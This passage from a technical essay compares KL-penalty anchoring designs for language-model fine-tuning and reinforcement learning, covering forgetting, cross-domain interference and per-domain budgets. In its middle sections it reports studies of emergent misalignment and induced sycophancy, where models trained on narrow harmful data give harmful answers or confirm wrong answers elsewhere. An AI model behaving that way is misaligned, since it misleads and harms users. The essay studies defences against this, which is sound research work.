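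This is the most direct evidence that the damage per nat differs between tasks. If the best coefficient is proportional to that damage, as in the earlier formula, β would have to be more than 200 times as large for general knowledge as for arithmetic. That ratio shouldn't be used to set β in a training run, though. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, and long responses can accumulate many nats that have no important effect. The large losses also came from supervised fine-tuning. With GRPO, no loss in the table exceeds 1.6 points, so an anchor would have little damage to prevent.

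The supervised rows don't fit well with the theory in *RL's Razor*. Keeping only a model's own correct answers should give exactly the nearest policy that always succeeds, so training on them should cause little drift. But Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per prompt, and the models probably memorized those answers instead of learning the distribution they came from. Sampling new answers at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting. In a simulation with simple bell curves, they also found that reinforcement learning starts to cause forgetting when the new task is far from anything the policy already does.

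### Interference among four domains

Forgetting is easier to find when a model trains on tasks one after another. Besides the joint run described earlier, *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* trained its four-billion-parameter Qwen model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn, then briefly on mathematics again. This run also had no KL penalty.

| Test domain | Before training | After code | After mathematics | After question answering | After writing | After the return to mathematics |
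|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.2 | 59.6 | 66.5 | 59.9 | 57.7 | 66.0 |
| Code | 29.6 | 52.7 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 51.1 |
| Question answering | 60.6 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| Creative writing | 82.4 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 86.5 | 86.0 |

The mathematics score fell by nearly nine points during the last two of the four main stages, mostly because of training on question answering, while the code and question-answering scores held steady. But the same question-answering data raised the untrained model's mathematics score from 43.2 to 55.3. The harm from drift on a task therefore depends on what the model has already learned and could lose, as well as on the task, so a damage estimate from one stage may not hold in the next.

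The interference was hard to locate. Over the whole network, the gradients for mathematics and question answering were almost at right angles, as they would be if the two tasks hardly affected each other, and training on each domain changed mostly different neurons. But the model used many of the same neurons when answering for both tasks. Of the neurons in the most active tenth for at least one of the two tasks, 52% were in the most active tenth for both, compared with 26% to 30% when writing was paired with any other domain. Where training on both tasks changed the same neurons, the changes were on average in opposite directions in some early layers and in similar directions in some middle ones.

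To test whether these places mattered, the researchers undid the question-answering changes in selected neurons, without further training. Reverting 1.3% of the units recovered 20% of the lost mathematics accuracy, while reverting the same number at random recovered none. A wider selection of 9.8%, which included attention weights, recovered 57% and lowered the question-answering score by 0.13 points. The short return to mathematics did better and gave the highest average of any model in the study, slightly above joint training. Each result came from a single run. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) adds that low forgetting alone doesn't show that training in stages can match joint training.

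To preserve the mathematics skill, the reference model would have to be the checkpoint from the end of the mathematics stage. A tighter anchor to the original model, which scored 43.2, would have undone the gain by pulling responses to mathematics prompts back toward that model.

Stages that include supervised fine-tuning can do far more damage. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics, web search, online-shopping tasks and instruction following, in that order. The search and shopping stages began with supervised fine-tuning to teach the format for using tools. The shopping stage cut the score on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition from 23.3 to 6.0, slightly below the untrained model's, and the search score from 45.2 to 14.6. Instruction-following training then raised them to 10.2 and 33.5, although it included no mathematics or search. A general-knowledge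 score that had fallen from 79.2 to 67.3 returned to 79.5. Some of the abilities that seemed lost must therefore have survived in the weights.

### What a penalty on the training prompts leaves out

For a small change δ in the weights, the KL divergence on the prompts of domain $k$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}_k\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F_k\,\delta,$$

where the matrix $F_k$ (the Fisher information) describes how strongly each direction of change affects the responses in that domain. During mathematics training, the usual penalty depends only on $F_{\text{math}}$. Suppose an update moves the policy 0.01 nats on mathematics prompts and 1 nat on chat prompts. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.0005, whereas the same penalty on chat prompts would be 0.05. A designer would need a β 100 times as large on mathematics to discourage this update equally, which would also block most useful learning.

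The penalty can still protect chat if the two matrices are similar, because anything that disturbs chat then also disturbs mathematics. The science scores in Shah and colleagues' experiments suggest that how the training program estimates and applies the penalty can affect other domains too.

Emergent misalignment provides a severe test. This is the tendency of a model trained on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several defenses during supervised fine-tuning of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on flawed answers about code, law, medicine or security, with the KL penalty measured on those same examples. A good defense should keep the model harmless on general questions but still let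 it learn the narrow task, which here means giving flawed answers. These are averages over the four datasets:

| Defense | Harmful answers to general questions | Flawed answers on the narrow task | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty on the training examples | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Adding 5% random ordinary examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
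| Adding 5% selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The selected examples were ordinary exchanges that an aligned model finds much more probable than misaligned models do, with refusals removed.

The KL penalty prevented more than 90% of the spillover even though it was never computed on general questions, so constraining the model in one domain also limits drift in others. But it cut learning of the narrow task by almost half. On an arithmetic task that swapped the meanings of the operators, models got 30% to 38% of the answers right without a defense and at most 1% with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, so it probably interferes most when a task contradicts what the model already does. With GRPO on grade-school mathematics, accuracy was 90.7% without a penalty, 87.7% with a β of 0.1, and 93.7% when training alternated the mathematics with one-fifth as much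 ordinary data.

### Anchoring on other prompts

A designer can instead measure the KL divergence on prompts from outside the training task. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues did this while training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice. The aim was again to confine the bad advice to medicine, and the anchor used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior. Adding these examples to the training data did not improve behavior elsewhere, and giving them more weight improved it only by reducing performance on the medical task. Of the seven methods they tested, a KL penalty on the same examples and DPO on pairs of good and bad answers gave the best trade-offs.

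Mixing and anchoring probably differ because they train the model to do different things. Training on 300 answers teaches the model to reproduce those answers, which it can do even as the rest of its behavior changes. A KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model's whole next-token distribution at each position, and its gradient is zero until the policy starts to drift.

The protection depends on the choice of prompts. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using examples in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The model became more inclined to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine. Only corrective examples about common divisors, not those about more distant subjects, protected its answers on that topic. The results varied a good deal between the six random seeds.

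Prompts from earlier tasks should therefore work well for preserving those tasks. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that a KL penalty on such prompts leads to the least forgetting of the methods it compares, even when the model generates the old examples itself. Training on the examples does almost as well in those experiments, perhaps because the generated examples closely resemble the original training data. By contrast, the 300 examples used by Azarbal and colleagues covered only a small part of the behavior they were meant to protect.

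More distant prompts sometimes help too. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), a student model learns grade-school mathematics from a specialist teacher. Adding coding prompts, for which the original model was the teacher, improved five of eight scores outside the training domain. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition rose by 6.7 points to 67.5%, a gain equal to two of its 30 problems, while the grade-school score fell by only 0.2 points.

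Even on suitable prompts, a penalty that relies on the policy's own samples can miss a behavior that has become rare. If the policy produces an old kind of response 1% of the time, a batch of 64 samples contains none 53% of the time. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proposes mixing stored old responses into every batch and reweighting the samples so that the average gradient stays the same. If stored responses make up one-fifth of the samples, no weight needs to exceed 1.25.

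An anchor also protects a model only while it is in place. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment returned after a little more training without the penalty. They attribute this to the broadly misaligned solution being easier to reach than the narrow one, because it requires smaller changes to the weights.

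### Three designs for a mixed run

Suppose a training run contains equal numbers of mathematics and chat prompts. A limit of 10 nats on the average KL divergence allows 10 nats in each domain, but also 19 in one and 1 in the other. If rewards are normally distributed, a single β produces the second split when the standard deviation of the rewards is about 4.4 times as large in one domain as in the other. By the common-price theorem, this split is the most efficient if drift is equally harmful in both domains, but the limit does not prevent the 19 nats from falling in the domain where drift does more harm. A baseline in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) uses a single β of 0.01 on prompts drawn evenly from all domains.

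The second design gives each domain its own budget $\varepsilon_k$ and its own multiplier $\beta_k$. The run then maximizes

$$\sum_k p_k\Big(\mathbb{E}[r_k]-\beta_k\,\mathrm{KL}_k\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the domain's share of the prompts. Ziegler and colleagues' controller, applied to each domain separately, gives the update

$$\beta_k\;\leftarrow\;\beta_k\left[1+0.1\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_k}{\varepsilon_k}-1,\;-0.2,\;0.2\right)\right],$$

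where $D_k$ is the measured divergence on that domain's prompts and clip is the same 20% cutoff as before. With budgets of 10 nats and measured distances of 19 and 1, the first multiplier rises by 2% per update and the second falls by 2%. A single controller would find the average exactly on target and change nothing.

Each $D_k$ measures how far the policy currently is from the reference model on domain $k$, so it includes drift caused by training on other domains. If mathematics training causes drift on chat, the chat multiplier rises. But with ten equally common domains, each estimate uses only a tenth of the batch and is about three times as noisy. The anchor also keeps weakening on any domain that never uses up its budget. At 2% per update, $\beta_k$ falls to a thousandth of its starting value in about 340 updates and takes about as long to recover, so a minimum value is advisable in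 case an exploit appears late in the run.

The drift budget for each domain should depend on how much that drift damages the others. A designer could train on each domain alone at several anchor strengths, and measure both the distance from the reference model on that domain's prompts and the performance lost on the other domains. The reversal in the four-domain study is a reason to repeat these measurements when the starting checkpoint changes.

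The third design adds an anchor on a collection $\mathcal{H}$ of prompts that have no reward in training:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta_h\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{H}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

If the policy could set its response to each prompt separately, it would keep its held-out responses unchanged without losing any reward, however large $\beta_h$ was. The $\beta_h$ term therefore restricts learning only where weight changes that raise reward on the training tasks would also change the held-out responses. It doesn't discourage the policy from exploiting the reward on the training prompts, so a domain with an unreliable reward still needs its own anchor.

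Suppose the designer allows 10 nats on each training domain and 1 nat on a set of held-out safety prompts, and the policy has moved 19, 1 and 4 nats. With a controller for each multiplier, the designs would respond as follows:

| Design | Mathematics (19 nats) | Chat (1 nat) | Safety prompts (4 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average budget | No change | No change | Not measured |
| A budget for each domain | Tighter | Looser | Not measured |
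| An anchor on held-out prompts | Not measured | Not measured | Tighter |

The designs can be combined, but this requires running both models on the extra prompts. The experiments above support the third design, though mostly in supervised fine-tuning, and none of them tests separate multipliers in a mixed run.

A held-out anchor can also block improvements. In the four-domain study, training on code alone raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 59.6, and an anchor on mathematics prompts would have resisted that change. The held-out prompts should therefore cover behavior the designer wants to preserve, such as refusing dangerous requests, and not skills the training might improve. A policy can stay close to the reference model on the anchored prompts and still change on others, so the designer also needs separate test prompts that appear in neither the training data nor the anchor.
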